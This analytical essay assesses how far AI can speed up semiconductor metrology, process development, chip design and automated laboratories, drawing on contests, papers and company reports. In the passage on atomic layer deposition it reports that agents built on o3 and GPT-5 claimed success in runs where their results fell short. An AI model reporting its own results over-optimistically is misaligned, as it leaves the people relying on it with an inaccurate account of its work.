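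### Gaps in today's measurements

A gauge is customarily expected to measure to within a tenth of the tolerance it checks. If a line 16 nm wide may vary by 10%, or 1.6 nm, the gauge should therefore measure to within 0.16 nm, about the width of an atom. The best microscopes can repeat a reading that well. Lorusso reports that readings of lines in very thin resist agreed to within 0.12 to 0.13 nm.

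It is easier for an instrument to repeat a reading on one sample than to measure different samples correctly. Fabs usually check their instruments on a specially chosen "golden" wafer, which will not reveal errors that change with the slope of a line's sides or the material under it. When IRDS counted such errors and the differences between machines, it found that line-width measurement did not meet the industry's needs. Overlay measurement had also fallen behind.

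Noise can make a good line look bad. A microscope measures a line's roughness by finding its edges at many points, and errors in finding them look like extra roughness:

measured roughness² = true roughness² + noise²

IRDS puts the noise at 0.5 to 2 nm. If the true roughness is 1 nm and the noise is 2 nm, the measured roughness is 2.2 nm. Halving the true roughness would lower the measurement only to 2.1 nm, so an engineer might conclude that the change had done little. Engineers can estimate the noise and subtract it, but the result is sensitive to small errors in the estimate.

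IRDS warns that as devices shrink, it is getting harder to infer what is happening inside a chip from a test structure beside it. More of the important surfaces in new transistors are also buried under other layers. The 2024 edition, *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2024 Metrology* (Obeng, Mansfield and colleagues, 2025), again presents new devices and materials as sources of measurement problems.

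NIST's *Metrology Gaps in the Semiconductor Ecosystem* (2023) drew on two industry workshops to identify seven "grand challenges". The needs it lists include fast ways to find defects without destroying the chip, better measurements of buried features, and statistical methods for rare but catastrophic EUV defects. It also calls for reliable ways to estimate how wrong a computer model might be, which would matter a lot if AI predictions began to replace measurements.

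### Mirrors and masks for EUV

Measurement also held back the machines that make chips, as Tinsley found with its EUV mirrors. The light's short wavelength explains why the measurement had to be so fine. By a standard rule of optics, an image stays nearly perfect as long as the light waves are out of step by less than about a fourteenth of a wavelength. A bump of height *h* on a mirror shortens the light's path by 2*h*, once on the way in and once on the way out. If six mirrors have independent errors of typical size *h*, the combined error is 2*h*√6, so the limit is

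*h* = *λ* / (14 × 2 × √6)

Under this rule, each mirror can be off by 0.2 nm for EUV light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and by 2.8 nm for 193 nm light. Lithography needs a better image than the rule guarantees, so today's EUV mirrors have to be accurate to about 0.1 nm.

The mask is also a mirror, and a bump only 1 nm high under its coating shifts EUV light by 15% of a wavelength, which can be enough to spoil the printed pattern. The same bump shifts 193 nm light by only 1%, so ordinary optical inspection can easily miss it. Inspecting the mask with EUV light is the most reliable check, but it requires a bright EUV source and precise mirrors, the same parts that delayed the lithography machine. The Japanese company Lasertec introduced the first such inspection machine for patterned masks in 2019, the year chipmakers began mass production with EUV.

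Chipmakers can also print a wafer with the mask and inspect the result. A flaw in the mask appears in the same place in every exposure, while random defects do not, so comparing a few exposures tells them apart. ASML promotes its many-beam machines for this and says they find defects that optical systems miss. The method uses up wafers and time on an EUV machine, but it works, so chipmakers could still produce chips without EUV-light inspection, though production was riskier and more expensive. When there was no way to measure the mirrors, by contrast, nothing was good enough to print with.

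### Getting more from less data with AI

AI can already make poor measurements more useful. Lorusso describes a neural network that removes noise from electron microscope images. In one test, a single processed frame gave nearly the same roughness spectrum (how much a line's edge wavers at each scale) as 64 unprocessed frames. Averaging 64 frames reduces random noise eightfold, but it takes 64 times as many electrons as a single frame. Using one frame instead could save a lot of time, and the lower electron dose would do less damage to the sample.

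But Lorusso's result does not show how well the network preserves rare defects. A roughness spectrum is an average over long stretches of edge, and the network should do best on averages because it has learned what edges normally look like and fills in what the noisy picture leaves out. It might smooth away a rare break as noise, or turn a patch of noise into something that looks like a break, and either error would hardly change the spectrum.

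Defects that the software invents are fairly easy to deal with. If it wrongly flags one contact in a million, a scan of 30 billion contacts produces 30,000 false alarms, alongside perhaps three real failures. A microscope that re-examines each flagged contact for one second, using more electrons, can tell them apart in just over eight hours. AI can also reduce the number of false alarms. An Applied Materials manager told Semiconductor Engineering that AI had cut manual review by as much as 50% in some fabs.

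Missed defects are worse, because nobody looks again at a place the software has passed. To measure how many it misses, engineers need defects at known locations. Lorusso's team made patterns with deliberate breaks and bridges, and a slow, careful microscope scan found almost all of those that printed. By the same rule as before, software would have to find 300 out of 300 such defects to show that it misses fewer than 1%. Even then, a new process may produce defects that don't look like the ones engineers thought to make.

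Training has the same weakness. *Defect Detection in Photolithographic Patterns Using Deep Learning Models Trained on Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that fabs have few pictures of the smallest defects, and that altering the existing ones does not seem to make up for the shortage. The paper instead uses artificial pictures for training, which can supply any number of examples, but only of defects that someone knows how to simulate.

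Another approach, called virtual metrology, is to predict a measurement without making it. imec explains that sensors on a machine record conditions such as power, temperature and gas flow, and a model uses these readings to predict properties such as film thickness for each wafer. A fab that measures one wafer in 25 could then estimate the other 24, and might notice a drifting machine much sooner.

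Estimates from a model that explains 90% of the variance in thickness still have errors about a third as large as the normal variation between wafers, since √0.1 is about 0.32. If a particle falls on the wafer or a new impurity gets into the gas, the sensor readings may not change. imec asks how the industry will guarantee that such data keep their physical meaning, and which new sensors the models will need.

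Predictions should work best in a factory that has made the same product for years. They are less reliable during the development of a new node, when engineers are deliberately changing the process and have little data from it. Yet faster measurements would speed up chip progress most during this stage. A good physical model could help by carrying over what engineers learned on older processes.

A fab could check its predictions by still measuring some wafers at random, including ones the model expects to be normal. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 of the wafers expected to be normal is bad, it would have to measure 3,000 of them and find none bad. A large fab makes that many wafers in a week, but a development team may need months, and has to start again whenever it changes the process enough to make the old results irrelevant.

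## Trials of AI in chip design and process development

AI could also save wafers by choosing better experiments. The most direct test so far comes from Lam Research, which makes etching machines. Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023), in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, had engineers and algorithms compete to develop the same etching process at the lowest cost.

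### Engineers against algorithms

The players had to etch a deep, narrow hole in a film of silicon dioxide, using a plasma (an electrically charged gas). They chose a recipe of 11 settings, including pressure, power, gas flows and temperature. A simulator then returned a picture of the hole and six measurements, such as its depth and width, each of which had to fall within a target range. Each recipe cost $1,000 for the wafer and its measurement, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000 for machine time. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of success, so guessing would take about 33,000 recipes on average.

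The players included three senior engineers with more than seven years' experience and three junior ones with less than a year. The engineers relied on what they knew about plasmas and nearly always changed one or two settings at a time. They got close to the target quickly, then struggled to meet all six requirements at once. Senior engineers spent about half as much as junior ones for the same progress, and the best of them finished for $105,000. At the engineers' average of four recipes per batch, $105,000 pays for 84 recipes in 21 batches.

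The three algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next recipe. Each algorithm made 100 attempts, starting each time from 32 random recipes. Only 13 of the 300 attempts beat the best engineer. To save computing time, Kanarik and colleagues stopped the other attempts when their cost reached $105,000, but let one run until it succeeded, at $739,000.

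Kanarik and colleagues think the algorithms failed because they had no information about plasmas and wasted experiments on hopeless recipes. The algorithms also ran one recipe per batch, so each recipe cost $2,000, compared with $1,250 in a batch of four. That extra cost was too small to explain the result, since the $739,000 attempt used about 385 recipes, which would have cost about $480,000 even at the engineers' price of $1,250 each.

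The cheapest approach was for the best engineer to start, then hand over the results so far and a narrower range for each setting to an algorithm. With the best algorithm and handover point, the median cost was $52,000, about half of what the engineer spent alone. The algorithm still had trouble finding a working recipe if the engineer handed over too early, and waiting too long added experiments that cost more than they were worth. Much of the benefit came from the narrower ranges, which made a random recipe 90 times as likely to succeed.

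Halving the cost doesn't necessarily halve the time. Suppose the engineer spent $20,000 of the $52,000 on four batches of four recipes, and the algorithm spent the other $32,000 on 16 batches of one. That makes 20 batches, against 21 for the engineer alone. If each batch took a week, the partnership would save half the money but only one week. An algorithm that proposed several good recipes per batch would save more time.

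The simulator matched real etching data only qualitatively. Real machines also drift, and incoming wafers vary, which is partly why Kanarik and colleagues ran the contest on a simulator. Both algorithms and engineers might do worse with this noise.

### Newer models on similar tasks

Language models are trained on a great deal of chemistry text, while the algorithms of 2023 started with no knowledge of chemistry. In *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, Yanguas-Gil (2026) tested whether this helps with atomic layer deposition, which grows a thin film by exposing the wafer to two gases in turn. Each gas should stop adding material once it has covered the surface, and the task is to find the shortest exposures that reach that point.

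Agents built on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 worked on five simulated processes without being told how fast each one reacted. They needed 5 to 26 trials on average and reported success in all but one of 200 runs, but some of those reports were too optimistic. Starting from a poor first guess on a slow process, the GPT-5 agent settled after 18 trials on exposures that grew only 86% of the full thickness per cycle. With a better first guess, it reached 99% in 8 trials. A good starting point also mattered in the etching contest.

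Repeated runs also gave different answers. In one case, the o3 agent's chosen exposures averaged about three seconds and typically varied by one second. The task had two settings instead of 11, and a simple formula simulated the machine, so success on it is weak evidence that the agents could handle harder processes. However, o3 and GPT-5 came out in 2025 and are well behind today's best models.

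Gu, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond*, reused the targets from the etching contest. They trained a small neural network to infer the settings that would produce the desired hole. It met the targets in five iterations, which they compare with 84 for the senior engineer and at least 20 for the engineer and algorithm working together.

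The comparison is unfair to the engineer because Gu and colleagues took the rival figures from the earlier contest, used a different simulation, and trained their network beforehand on a model of the process. Their method also uses data on how each measurement responds to each setting, which a computer can calculate for a simulated machine. On a real machine, engineers would have to either rely on the model for this data or vary each of the 11 settings in turn, which would take about 12 trials per iteration, or 60 in all.

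The winning recipe also had little margin for error. It produced a hole 2,256 nm deep, and the minimum acceptable depth was 2,250 nm, so a slight drift in a real machine could have made the recipe fail.

### Arranging the parts of a chip

AI's suggestions have already been used in real chips, mainly in their design. Google's AlphaChip arranges a chip's macros, which are large components such as blocks of memory. A good arrangement keeps the wires short and avoids crowding them. AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning. It places the macros one at a time, receives a score for the finished layout, and adjusts its choices to improve the next score. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that it produced layouts in under six hours, while Google's chip designers spent several weeks refining theirs with commercial software.

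Critics dispute whether AlphaChip beats older software. They compared it with simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout and, as it runs, becomes less likely to keep changes that make the layout worse. *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), a reply by AlphaChip's creators, argues that the critics had not first trained the system on other chips, as Google does, and had given it too little computing power.

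The critics have since tested a version that Google trained. A later revision of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) reports that simulated annealing still did better on a 7 nm design with 532 macros, in a fraction of the time and with less computing power. As of November 2025, the critics knew of no published independent reproduction of Google's results.

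Google has used AlphaChip on production chips, which shows that its layouts are good enough to manufacture, but older software that uses simulated annealing might have done just as well. If so, the weeks AlphaChip saved are a benefit of automation in general and are weak evidence of recent progress in AI.

Either way, the effect on the whole schedule is small. In Pat Gelsinger's example of an AI chip that takes three months to design and nine months to make and install, saving a month on layout would make the project 1.09 times as fast.

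Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is more general. Language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to remove unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google adopted the change for its next AI chip. As Whitfill and Wu mention, it also found algorithms that cut a language model's training time by 1%. That saves less than a day on a three-month training run, but Google could use the algorithms immediately on chips it already had, while the improved circuit had to wait for a new chip.

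### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI developed its first chip, Jalapeño, with the chip company Broadcom to run trained AI models. OpenAI (2026) reports that the work took nine months from initial design to tape-out, when designers send the finished design to the factory, and that its own models sped up parts of the work. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) counts from when OpenAI began hiring the team, which makes it about 16 months.

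The table starts from OpenAI's later date. The dates for the start of design and the first tests are calculated from the published intervals.

| Milestone | Date | Months since design began |
|---|---|---|
| Design begins | about February 2025 | 0 |
| Tape-out | November 2025 | 9 |
| Engineers start testing real chips | about May 2026 | 15 |
| Planned first use in data centres | end of 2026 | 22 |
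| Most of the planned production | end of 2027 | 34 |

If AI had completed the design instantly, the first use would still have come 13 months later, and most of the production 25 months later. The project would have reached first use 1.7 times as fast and most of its production 1.4 times as fast.

It is unclear how much time AI saved in the nine-month development, because nobody designed the same chip without AI for comparison. OpenAI believes this was the fastest development ever of an advanced chip of this type. Shan and colleagues see the timetable as evidence that AI is speeding up chip design, but they also credit heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team.

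The reported figures are clearer for two parts of the chip. With AI's help, designers cut 10% from the area of the matrix-multiplication circuits and 8% from the area of those that apply one instruction to many numbers at once. This leaves room for more computing on each wafer, which is valuable while wafers are scarce. The percentage reduction across the whole chip is smaller because these circuits cover only part of it.

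AI also helped after the chips arrived. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that code written by AI ran selected parts of one model 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code written by experts. Shan and colleagues saw better software more than double the chip's output at some settings in less than two weeks. OpenAI has also revised the chip to do about 25% more work per watt, a gain that is still expected rather than measured, since the new version was still in the factory in August.

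OpenAI measured 1.5 to 1.9 times as much peak work per watt on Jalapeño as on Nvidia's Blackwell systems. Shan and colleagues, who watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, think Nvidia's newer Rubin is the fairer comparison. Jalapeño also did more work per watt than Rubin did in its early results, and it cost about the same per unit of output.

OpenAI's Jalapeño chip could contribute to AI self-improvement by running AI systems that do research. But Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that it isn't designed for training new models, so OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia and others.

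OpenAI is well into developing a second version and has begun planning a third. Overlapping the projects lets new chips arrive more often, but it doesn't shorten the wait for any one chip. If later versions follow the same timetable, most chips of each version will arrive nearly three years after its design began, by which time the AI that helped design them will be long out of date.

### Where simulation can replace wafers

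OpenAI also built a simulator of Jalapeño that predicts the chip's measured performance to within 5%, according to Shan and colleagues. The simulator lets engineers test software without a chip. Simulation works well for this, as it does for finding design bugs, because the chip's logic follows known rules.

The optics of lithography are also well understood, so engineers can calculate much of how a mask will print. The software that distorts the mask's shapes follows a recipe, which can include tens of thousands of lines of rules for particular patterns. Fixing one pattern may spoil another, so engineers spend much of their time testing and revising the rules.

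Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *VPEvolve*, gave this job to a language model. The model had ten simulated trials for each of 20 small pieces of a circuit. After each trial, it recorded what had changed and where the worst error was, then used these notes to plan the next. The table shows the largest distance between a printed edge and its intended position, averaged over the ten pieces from each layer.

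| Method | Transistor gate layer | First wiring layer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 18.3 nm | 22.1 nm |
| Bayesian optimisation | 17.9 nm | 21.8 nm |
| Best rival language-model agent | 16.5 nm | 17.8 nm |
| VPEvolve | 5.4 nm | 15.7 nm |

Bayesian optimisation could only adjust existing settings, while the language models could write new rules. But the rival agents could write rules too, and most of them used the same model, so VPEvolve's advantage came largely from how it organised the work. When Li and colleagues stopped VPEvolve from updating its notes, its error on the gate layer rose to 8.1 nm. VPEvolve's model was fairly small and anyone can download it, so a stronger one might do better.

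These are savings in calculation and engineers' time. Li and colleagues printed no wafers, and the circuits came from an academic design kit for a 45 nm process, far behind those in today's factories. The software scored each recipe with a model of printing. If that model is wrong about how the photoresist behaves, a recipe can score well and still print badly. Chipmakers therefore adjust such models to match measurements of real wafers.

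Simulating a device, such as a transistor, falls between these cases. Engineers have good equations for how charge moves through a semiconductor, but they also need to know the shape and materials the factory will actually produce. *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that engineers should use simulation to eliminate most options, and save wafers for calibration and final checks. One of its best examples is devices that control light, whose physics is relatively simple. Designers of these devices have exceeded their efficiency targets with far fewer physical experiments.

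Etching is harder to simulate because ions, gases and surfaces interact in many ways. *EPreNet*, a paper on faster etching predictions, notes that an accurate simulation that follows individual particles takes several hours to days. The simulator in Lam's contest took less than ten minutes, partly because it divided space into steps of 25 nm, which made its results vary by about 2 nm. A neural network trained on slow simulations can give results much faster, but it also learns any errors in those simulations.

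Engineers can correct some of these mistakes with measurements from a few real wafers. *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data* (2026) describes how to do this for Bosch etching, which cuts deep trenches by alternately removing silicon and coating the walls to protect them. Engineers cut open a few etched wafers and measure the trenches with an electron microscope. A language model compares the real depth and wall angle with the simulated ones, then suggests how to adjust the simulator and gives a physical reason. Its suggestions guide the search for better simulator settings until there are enough results to train a statistical model.

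The method fits the simulator separately to each etching recipe. It can help engineers explore conditions close to those they have measured, but a very different recipe would require measurements on new wafers. Like virtual metrology, simulation is therefore less reliable for a new node.

Better simulation would still save a lot of time. The earlier example project with a full run and an ageing test took 46 weeks, or 28 with instant thinking. If simulation also replaced all its partial and priority runs, the project would take 16 weeks, making it about 2.9 times as fast as the original. The chipmaker would still need those 16 weeks for the full run and the ageing test, to check whether the simulations were right.

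### ASML's view of the next 10 to 15 years

TechSpot's *ASML says AI's effect on chipmaking will unfold* (2026) quotes ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, as saying that "the AI effect on society and industry" would take 10 to 15 years. The September 2026 headline suggested that ASML expected AI to change chipmaking slowly, but Fouquet's statement was broader and is not a forecast of how soon AI could speed up the development of chips or lithography machines.

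The TechSpot article does give reasons to expect chipmaking to change slowly. Future chips will depend on machines with larger apertures and on stacking circuits vertically. ASML has about 200 main suppliers for its EUV machines and roughly 2,000 companies in the wider supply chain, so it cannot increase production just by building more assembly plants. The article also reports that ASML aims to introduce high-aperture machines that use larger masks in 2033, which should raise productivity by 40%.

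ASML has an interest in this outlook. A chipmaker is more likely to buy expensive machines if it expects demand to last for many years, and investors are more likely to value ASML highly if they think rivals cannot catch up. Fouquet says the growing complexity of ASML's products has strengthened its competitive position. But the history of EUV also gives reason to expect long delays.

### Testing AI on real wafers

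A closed loop would need AI to improve both chip designs and the processes used to make the chips. OpenAI has gone furthest on design, but its Jalapeño chip relies on a process that TSMC had already developed. The process trials come closer to automating an engineer's work, but they took place in simulation. Success at each task separately would not show how much faster a combined loop could run, because a new process changes the rules that chip designers must follow, and problems with a design may require further changes to the process.

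Jalapeño's timetable gives a rough idea of the delay when only the chip design is new. If an improvement in AI takes 34 months to result in large numbers of better chips, a loop with an *R* of 2 can double its gains at most once every 34 months under Burtsev's formula. Instant design would reduce that to 25 months. Developing a new manufacturing process as well would usually take longer, though companies can do some of the design and process work at the same time.

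Repeating Lam's contest on real wafers would provide better evidence. Ten attempts by engineers and ten by a current AI, at $105,000 each, would cost about $2.1 million, about half a percent of the price of one high-aperture EUV machine. Making the comparison fair would be harder than funding it, because engineers and AI would need wafers from the same lots and would have to take turns on the same machines. The organisers should also record how many days each attempt takes, since the cheapest way to develop a process may not be the fastest.

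## What automated laboratories have achieved

Trials of AI in chip process development have mostly used simulated machines. Chemists and biologists have let software choose real experiments, which robots carry out. Their automated laboratories, also called self-driving or autonomous laboratories, give some idea of how much AI could speed up physical research.

### How the loop works

In an automated laboratory, software proposes an experiment, robots run it, instruments measure the result, and the software updates its model and proposes another. One of the simplest of these laboratories mixes dyes to match a target colour. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) reports that the laboratory completed six campaigns of 48 rounds each without human help. The campaigns took a little over 24 hours in all, or about five minutes a round.

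The software usually chooses experiments by Bayesian optimisation, as the algorithms in Lam's etching contest did. A model predicts how well each recipe would do and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. Suppose the software is searching for the temperature with the highest yield of a chemical. It has run several experiments near 60 °C and predicts a yield of 70% there, give or take 2 points. It has run none near 90 °C, where it predicts 62%, give or take 12. One common rule adds the two numbers and picks the temperature with the highest total. The total is 72 at 60 °C and 74 at 90 °C, so the software tries 90 °C. If the yield there is 58%, the prediction and the uncertainty for 90 °C both fall, and the software goes back to 60 °C.

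A language model can also choose the experiments. In the dye task, one matched the target in fewer rounds than Bayesian optimisation did. In *La Agente Óptima* (2026), a language model sets up a Bayesian search, lets it run, and steps in only when the results need interpreting. This combined system raised the yield of a chemical reaction from 30% to 59% in five days and 23 experiments, at a lower cost than a campaign directed by people. The best approach in Lam's etching contest divided the work in the same way, but with an experienced engineer in place of the language model.

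### Fewer experiments or faster ones

Researchers measure the benefit of choosing experiments well with the acceleration factor:

acceleration factor = experiments a reference method needs / experiments the system needs

The acceleration factor compares how many experiments two methods need to reach the same result. If random choices take 60 experiments to find a good recipe and an algorithm takes 10, the acceleration factor is 6. A chemist who does two experiments a day would need 30 days with random choices and 5 days with the algorithm. A robot that does ten a day would need 6 days with random choices and one day with the algorithm. The robot and the algorithm together are 30 times as fast as the chemist choosing at random, but the acceleration factor includes only the sixfold reduction in experiments.

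*Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 33 published acceleration factors, which range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6.

Most of these figures compare an algorithm with random choices or an evenly spaced grid, which are easy to beat. Only two of the 33 involve human choices. Both are 1.3, and one of them compares people with random choices, not with an algorithm. The acceleration factor depends heavily on the reference method. In the etching contest, one algorithm had a factor of about 86 over random guessing but needed more than four times as many recipes as the best engineer.

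People do better than algorithms at the start, when their background knowledge counts most. Adesiji and colleagues describe a test in which 50 expert chemists and an algorithm tried to raise the yield of a reaction, using results a laboratory had already collected. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments. The algorithm had overtaken them by the fifteenth, and within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did.

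The acceleration factor also depends on how good a result must be to count as success. Random search needs 69 experiments for an even chance of finding a recipe in the top 1%, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5, and 693 for one in the top 0.1%. If an algorithm needs 10 experiments for the easier target and 20 for the harder one, its acceleration factor is about 7 for the first and 35 for the second. A laboratory searching for tough barrel-shaped structures had an acceleration factor of 18 if the target was the best design from a grid search, and 56 if it was the best design the algorithm found.

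Algorithms also tend to save a larger share of experiments on harder problems, where there are more settings to adjust. The comparison between an algorithm and a person that gave a factor of 1.3 had only one setting, temperature.

Only seven of the 33 comparisons ran both methods as new physical experiments. The rest used old data or computer models. The median for the seven is 18, so there is no sign that replaying old data inflates the figures. Selective reporting is a bigger worry. Only about 40% of the 111 studies that Adesiji and colleagues examined made a comparison, and laboratories may prefer to publish flattering ones. The counts often leave out the experiments needed to set up the laboratory and decide which range of settings to search.

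Better instruments can speed up research without any change in how the software chooses experiments. Some laboratories pump chemicals through a narrow channel and measure what comes out once the flow has settled. For a ten-minute reaction, one measurement takes 20 to 30 minutes, according to AIChE's *Speeding Up “Self-Driving” Labs*. NC State's *Researchers Hit ‘Fast Forward’ on Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs* (2025) describes a system that keeps changing the mixture as it flows and takes a reading every half second. In tests on tiny crystals of cadmium selenide, it collected at least ten times as much data in the same time. Twenty minutes would give 2,400 readings instead of one, but neighbouring readings are nearly the same, so together they provide far less than 2,400 times as much information.

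### The A-Lab and its missing discoveries

The best-known automated laboratory is the A-Lab, which makes inorganic powders at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the lab had made 41 "novel" compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

The targets were compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. For each one, software trained on published recipes suggested ingredients and a temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them in one of four furnaces, ground up the product and measured it with X-rays. If less than half of the product was the target, the software used the results so far to suggest another recipe. The A-Lab tested 353 recipes, about 21 a day.

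X-rays bounce off a crystal most strongly at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged. To identify a powder, the A-Lab's software compared the measured pattern of peaks with calculated patterns. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed the results in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

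A reanalysis found at least one error in 35 of the 36 samples that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes. In 18, the calculated X-ray diffraction pattern fitted the measured one very badly. The most common error, in 24 samples, was overlooking disorder in the crystal. The predictions gave every atom a fixed place, but in real crystals two metals often share the same places at random. A predicted ordered structure may therefore seem new even if chemists have known the disordered version for decades.

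X-ray measurements can sometimes distinguish the ordered and disordered versions of a compound. An ordered crystal of magnesium, nickel and oxygen should produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees, but the A-Lab's measurement had no such peak. For one compound of tin, antimony, lead and oxygen, however, the two patterns are nearly identical, because tin and antimony have almost the same number of electrons and scatter X-rays almost equally. Leeman and colleagues think the A-Lab made the known version of this compound, a relative of the pigment Naples yellow.

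In December 2023, Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied to early criticism with more data. Chemistry World quotes him as having "no doubt" that a human could analyse the samples better, but he said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. In a 2026 *Author Correction* to the paper, Szymanski and colleagues explain that "novel" had meant new to the A-Lab's software, not necessarily new to science. They removed one target that had been in the training data by mistake and reanalysed the other 40 reported successes by hand, confirming 36 and finding four inconclusive.

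The corrected score is 36 out of 57 targets, but the corrected version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* counts a partly disordered form of the target as a success, and many samples contain large amounts of other products. Chemists who announce a new material normally need a nearly pure sample. The A-Lab can often make a requested compound, which is useful, but the work did not establish that any of the compounds was new.

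The A-Lab's loop of learning from failed attempts produced only six of its 36 successes. The other 30 came from the initial recipes, which the software based on published ones. Of the 17 targets that the A-Lab could not make, 11 involved slow reactions that might have needed more heat, more time or another round of grinding, none of which its learning software could order. People made two more targets by regrinding some samples and heating them further.

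Making samples had become faster than identifying them reliably. According to Berkeley Lab's *Meet the Autonomous Lab of the Future* (2023), the A-Lab can process 50 to 100 times as many samples as a person. Suppose a chemist needs a day to make a sample and half a day to identify it. If robots make it 100 times as fast but the chemist still has to identify it, the whole job is only about three times as fast. The chemist could save time by checking only the samples the software classifies as successes, but would then miss any new material it misclassified as a failure.

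### GPT-5 and protein production

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used GPT-5 to look for cheaper ways to make proteins without living cells. In this method, researchers take an extract of broken-up bacteria and add DNA for the protein they want and a mixture of chemicals. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, and robots at Ginkgo's laboratory in Boston tested them on plates with 384 wells. Each plate held 78 mixtures, with four copies of each. The reactions usually took 20 hours, and then an instrument measured how brightly the protein glowed.

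*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) reports six rounds of experiments in six months, which tested 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates. The best mixture made the test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the published record of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre. Only two of the 480 plates had serious design errors.

GPT-5's share of the improvement is uncertain. Between the third and fourth rounds, Ginkgo's staff improved the DNA and the bacterial extract, and gave the model internet access, more detailed data and the paper that reported the earlier record. Performance then jumped, but nobody can tell which change was responsible. Smith and colleagues also took the record's figures from that paper instead of repeating its recipe in their own laboratory, and they did not compare GPT-5 with a search by people or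 by Bayesian optimisation.

A litre of the best mixture cost about $1,280, compared with $1,676 for the earlier recipe. Most of the saving came from using less extract and DNA, which was apparently not GPT-5's choice, because Ginkgo's standard procedure put the same amounts of both into every reaction. GPT-5 still had to find mixtures that worked well with those smaller amounts.

GPT-5 also helped make the measurements more consistent. In its notes on the first round, it pointed out that copies of the same mixture differed by more than 40%. Staff changed some of the chemical solutions so that the machines could dispense them more accurately, and the typical variation fell to 17%. Reducing random variation that much cuts the number of copies needed for a given precision to about a fifth.

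People still did a good deal of the work. They wrote the robots' procedures, bought the ingredients GPT-5 suggested, prepared the DNA and extract, and loaded and unloaded the machines. They also ran the final tests by hand in larger tubes. The tubes let in more oxygen than the plates, so the quick plate tests were an imperfect guide to the final results. The cheapest mixture made 3.04 grams per litre in a tube but only 0.29 on a plate. Another made 0.78 on a plate but slightly less than the first in a tube, although its plate readings varied a lot.

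OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes iteration as the bottleneck in much of life science. The project took six months, but six 20-hour reactions take only five days. The rest of the time went on tasks such as preparing materials, running dozens of plates in each round and improving the procedure. Better organisation could shorten much of that, and the last three rounds took just two months.

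### People and robots in the laboratory

Automated laboratories also need people when something breaks. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports that the A-Lab alerts a graduate student if a rack jams or a sample spills at night. The student logs in, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem.

Language models make the robots easier to use. At the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an AI system called AutoLabs turns a scientist's goal into instructions for a robot, but it still needs an expert's supervision, according to *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026). *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that mistakes matter more in a laboratory than in text, because a wrong command can damage equipment or waste scarce materials. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes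 that a few successful demonstrations cannot show how often rare accidents happen. Even 100 runs without an accident are compatible with an accident rate of 3%.

Governments are paying for more such work. In October 2026 the US Department of Energy chose SLAC, a national laboratory in California, to lead a project on autonomous discovery of catalysts. SLAC will take part in eight other projects under the same programme, the Genesis Mission, including work on microelectronics (SLAC, 2026). The announcement concerns funding, so there are no results to judge yet.

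Liam Fedus, one of ChatGPT's creators, also wants AI to move from mathematics into the laboratory, according to 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026). Results will be harder to check there, because a computer can check a formal proof, but sensors or people have to confirm whether a robot's action worked.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) discusses robots that improve themselves, using the example of a robot arm that keeps missing its grip. If its sensor registers a light touch as a firm hold, the robot will learn from a false success and repeat the mistake. Every attempt also takes time, wears down the gripper and may require someone to put the object back. An AI that edits its own code can usually undo a failed change by restoring the old version, but restoring a robot's software does not repair a broken part.

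With experience, such a robot can get better at gripping, at learning new tasks, or at choosing how to train. Luo and colleagues found evidence for all three. For recursive self-improvement, the robot's system would also have to use what it had learned to get better at improving its own training, and then do so again. None of the physical studies the team reviewed had isolated a gain of that kind. They propose an experiment with two rounds of improvement to look for one.

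This matters most for the chip production loop, in which robots would build and run factories. The evidence comes mainly from robots handling objects, and the review excludes robots that design or rebuild their own bodies. Factory robots could become much more useful without improving themselves in this strict sense, because engineers and AI researchers could improve them.

### What carries over to chipmaking

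Automated laboratories do best with short, cheap trials that can run in parallel. The table shows the minimum time for six rounds if each round depends on the one before. For chip runs, it uses the waits assumed earlier for partial and ordinary full runs.

| Experiment | Wait per round | Six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing dyes | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Making proteins | 20 hours | 5 days |
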